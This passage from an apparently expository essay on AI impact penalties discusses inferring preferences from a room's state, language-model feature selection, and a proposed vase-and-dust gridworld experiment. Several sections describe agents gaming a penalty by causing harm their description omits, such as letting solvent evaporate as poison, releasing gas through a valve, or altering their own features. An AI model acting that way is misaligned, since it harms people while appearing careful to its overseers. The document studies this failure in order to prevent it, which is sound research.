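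Turner replied that impact penalties are meant both to stop a very capable agent from seizing power and to prevent ordinary side effects. He thought a clean solution to the first problem, if one exists, would not need semantic structure. He expected counting options to solve much of the second, but thought a full solution would need semantic structure, because some effects depend on values (pigeons or cats) and others are too far away to affect the agent's own options.

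Krakovna wanted to use as little semantic structure as possible but agreed that a penalty was unlikely to work without any. She thought an agent might learn what it needs by observing how people have arranged the world, without explicit instruction. The other researcher answered that this also brings in human judgement, because "not too different from the world that already exists" contains an enormous amount of semantic structure when that world is the real one. By then they mostly disagreed about where the information comes from.

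### How much information

Krakovna's position lies between a value-free penalty and full value learning. In the AXRP interview, she said that human preferences can enter through the description of states on which the penalty is defined and through the weights on the options the agent can reach. Armstrong similarly argued that a penalty requires "some but not all" of human preferences. People with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact, so the penalty needs only the preferences they share.

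In the room with a vase and 20 grains of dust, that part could be as little as one judgement for each of the 21 features. These judgements are much less useful if the list omits something important, such as poison gas.

An agent can also ask for human feedback only when it needs it. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of subtracting it from the reward. They also describe a system by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that chooses the most informative questions to ask a person about which features it may change. One question would settle the bucket case, but the agent must first notice that it needs to ask, and it has no reason to do so if the penalty has already merged all water into one state.

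### Preferences left in a room

Krakovna's preferred source of weights does not require asking people questions. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot arrives. An intact vase in a busy room suggests that someone has been avoiding it. Similarly, in an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a robot can infer from a pristine carpet that people have deliberately kept off it.

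The method considers many possible reward functions for the person, whom Shah and colleagues call Alice. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the actions she could have taken that would have left the room as it is now. It then chooses the reward function that makes the present state most likely, with an adjustment that favours small weights.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and half of the equally short routes would have broken the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, the chance that it is still intact is $(1/2)^5$, or 1/32. If she always avoids it, the chance is 1, so an intact vase is 32 times as likely if she cares. The exact pattern of dust that a draught rearranges is equally likely whatever she wants, so it provides no evidence, and the method gives it no weight without needing a separate test for irrelevance.

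Shah and colleagues tried this in several gridworlds. In one, a toy train ran around a track, and the description had a separate feature for each place the train could be and another for whether it was broken. A robot with a simple penalty on changed features immediately broke the train, because that kept the train's location the same. The inferred reward put no weight on any location and a negative weight on a broken train, so a robot using it left the train alone. A robot with the relative reachability penalty also left the train alone, because breaking it is irreversible.

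The same reasoning explains the method's main failure. In another room, the vase stood in the robot's path but far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase was equally likely to be intact whether or not she cared about it, so the method gave it almost no weight and the robot broke it. The method cannot distinguish something nobody cares about from something nobody had occasion to disturb based on the state of a room alone. When the robot was uncertain where Alice had started, it spared the vase because some of her possible routes passed through the vase's location.

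Shah and colleagues give a similar example on a larger scale. People need oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did nothing to put it there, so the method would not infer that they want it. Poison gas presents the same problem, because the air in most rooms is breathable without anyone working to keep it that way.

The inferred weights can also be wrong in ways that happen to do no harm. When Alice had put a battery in the train to keep it running, the method attributed this partly to a dislike of batteries. When the method was given her starting position, it assigned carpets a small positive weight because her likely routes crossed them.

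Shah and colleagues also wrote the features by hand, including one for the number of broken vases, and gave the robot an exact model of its surroundings. The experiments therefore test whether a program can weight a good list of features, not whether it can find one. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the handwritten features with learned ones and trained a model to reconstruct past actions. In simulated robot environments, the program reproduced a specific skill from a single state. This is progress towards realistic settings, but reproducing a skill is a different task from deciding which side effects matter.

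### Goals from language models

Heitzig and Potham give a further reason for their proposal to take possible goals from large language models. Training such a model mostly requires statistical data about human goals, so the designer would not need data about any particular person. They believe this would reduce the risk that the assistant acts on a wrong idea of someone's goals, but leave empirical tests of their approach to a companion paper.

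The proposal amounts to the goal test with text as the source of information about people. It should work for dust, shards and poison gas, because writers often mention clean floors, cut feet and suffocation but almost never mention one exact pattern of dust. The bucket is harder because people do keep mementoes, so a general list of human goals gives some reason to preserve the water in every bucket. To tell whether the water in a particular bucket matters, the assistant needs evidence about that bucket, such as a label or something the widow said.

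*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this use with a robot arm that carried a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers described the positions and rotations of the arm and everything around it. Given an instruction and a demonstration, the language model GPT-4o marked which numbers mattered. The robot then learned a reward function that changed as little as possible when random noise altered the others. The full method, which also used GPT-5 to clarify vague instructions, performed up to 15% better than earlier language-based methods and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

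A language model can usefully sort variables by relevance to an instruction, but a side-effect penalty requires a different kind of relevance. For the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", Hwang and colleagues count it as correct to ignore everything except the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand, which means ignoring the person's position. Side effects are by definition changes the task did not call for, so a list of what matters to the task can omit what the penalty should protect.

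Other recent tests cover neighbouring abilities:

- *CAPSafe* (2026) gives models a household scene with the properties of its objects and asks whether a robot's action would be hazardous. The prompt names kinds of danger to look for, such as injury from sharp objects. Spilling a widow's bathwater endangers nobody.
- *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) put a key in a gridworld that had no door to unlock. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. A model that can say a key is useless may therefore still act as though it matters.
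- *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained agents on examples of mistakes. In new tasks that left it unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions learned to ask. An agent facing the bucket would need that habit.

These results make it plausible that language models can easily supply a rough first list of relevant features. They don't yet show how often such a list would omit something important, which matters more for a penalty than how much trivial detail the list leaves out.

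### Effects in ignored detail

An agent can lower its penalty without doing less damage, by causing damage that its description of the world doesn't record. Suppose a robot must dispose of some solvent. It can pour the solvent into a drum, which changes a recorded feature and has a penalty of 0.5, or let it evaporate as a colourless poison, which the description omits. The drum is quicker, which is worth 0.01 in reward. With no penalty, the robot uses the drum, but with any penalty weight $\beta$ above 0.02, it lets the solvent evaporate. An incomplete penalty can therefore be worse than none, and raising $\beta$ strengthens the incentive to cause unrecorded damage.

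Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Of two reactions with the same output, it prefers the one with less waste, even if that waste is toxic and the other reaction's waste is only oxygen. Adjusting $\beta$ either shuts the plant down or leaves it at risk of releasing poison. They also warn that an advanced agent might benefit from changing its own features to predict better, and the designer would then no longer control their granularity. If the penalty still used the old features, the agent could foresee effects that the penalty did not cover.

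Hwang and colleagues dealt with a milder form of the problem. Deleting every variable that the language model marks as irrelevant makes the robot very sensitive to the model's errors, because a wrongly deleted variable is gone completely. So they kept those variables in the reward function's input and trained the function to respond less to them.

Counting too much detail can also cause damage directly, as it did when the robot broke the toy train. But a designer can detect that error by looking at the penalties, which are high for trivial changes. A harm omitted from the description is harder to detect, because the agent's penalty is low and its behaviour looks careful.

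There is little evidence on this point. The chemical plant is a thought experiment, and the solvent example is only arithmetic. The closest experimental result comes from Klassen and colleagues' floor-tile problem, where changing fewer facts did more harm, but the planner there could not hide its effects.

### An experiment with added grains

The toy train's location features are irrelevant variables, and Klassen and colleagues added duplicate objects that no listed goal involved. Neither experiment measures how the number of broken vases changes as irrelevant variables are gradually added under a reachability penalty. One could test this in a vase gridworld by adding between 0 and 20 grains of dust.

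In this example, every route to the goal permanently disturbs all the grains of dust. Reaching the goal is worth 1 by the long route and 1.1 by a shortcut through the vase. The agent receives its penalty once, at the end, measured against a baseline of having done nothing. One group of agents has $\beta$ fixed at 0.5, which protects the vase when there is no dust. For the other group, the designer retunes $\beta$ for each number of grains, setting it just below the highest value at which the agent still does its task.

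The formulas predict the largest number of grains at which a perfect planner would still spare the vase.

| Goals in the average | Fixed $\beta$ | Retuned $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Complete states, equal weights | 1 | 2 |
| Single features, equal weights | 1 | 9 |
| Single features, with the vase weighted ten times as much as a grain | 14 | all 20 |
| States grouped by the vase's condition | all 20 | all 20 |

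With complete states, retuning protects the vase against only one more grain. The vase's share of the retuned penalty is $1/(2(2^k - 1))$ for $k$ grains, which falls below the shortcut's value of 0.1 at the third grain. With equally weighted features, the share is $1/k$, which falls to 0.1 at the tenth grain.

Trained agents make mistakes, so the experiment would measure the percentage of vases they break and compare it with these thresholds. It should also include grains the agent can put back and grains that drift on their own, since irrelevant detail has different effects in each case. With 20 grains there are more than two million combinations of dust and vase, too many to compare in pairs for every position of the agent, but the objects are independent, so a program can calculate the penalty from the formula. Another group of agents could adjust $\beta$ while running, as *Calibrating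 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* does to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations. These agents would need a signal that a broken vase is a violation, and that signal would count as information about people.

The experiment also needs a harm that some of the descriptions omit. For example, opening a valve could release a colourless gas but spare the agent a recorded change, such as moving a box out of the way. The last row of the table looks best when a broken vase is the only harm, but an agent whose description groups states by the conditions of the vase and the box would open the valve whenever the penalty avoided outweighed the effort. Counting gas releases as well as broken vases would show how much of the protection each remedy gives the vase comes with harm to something its description omits.
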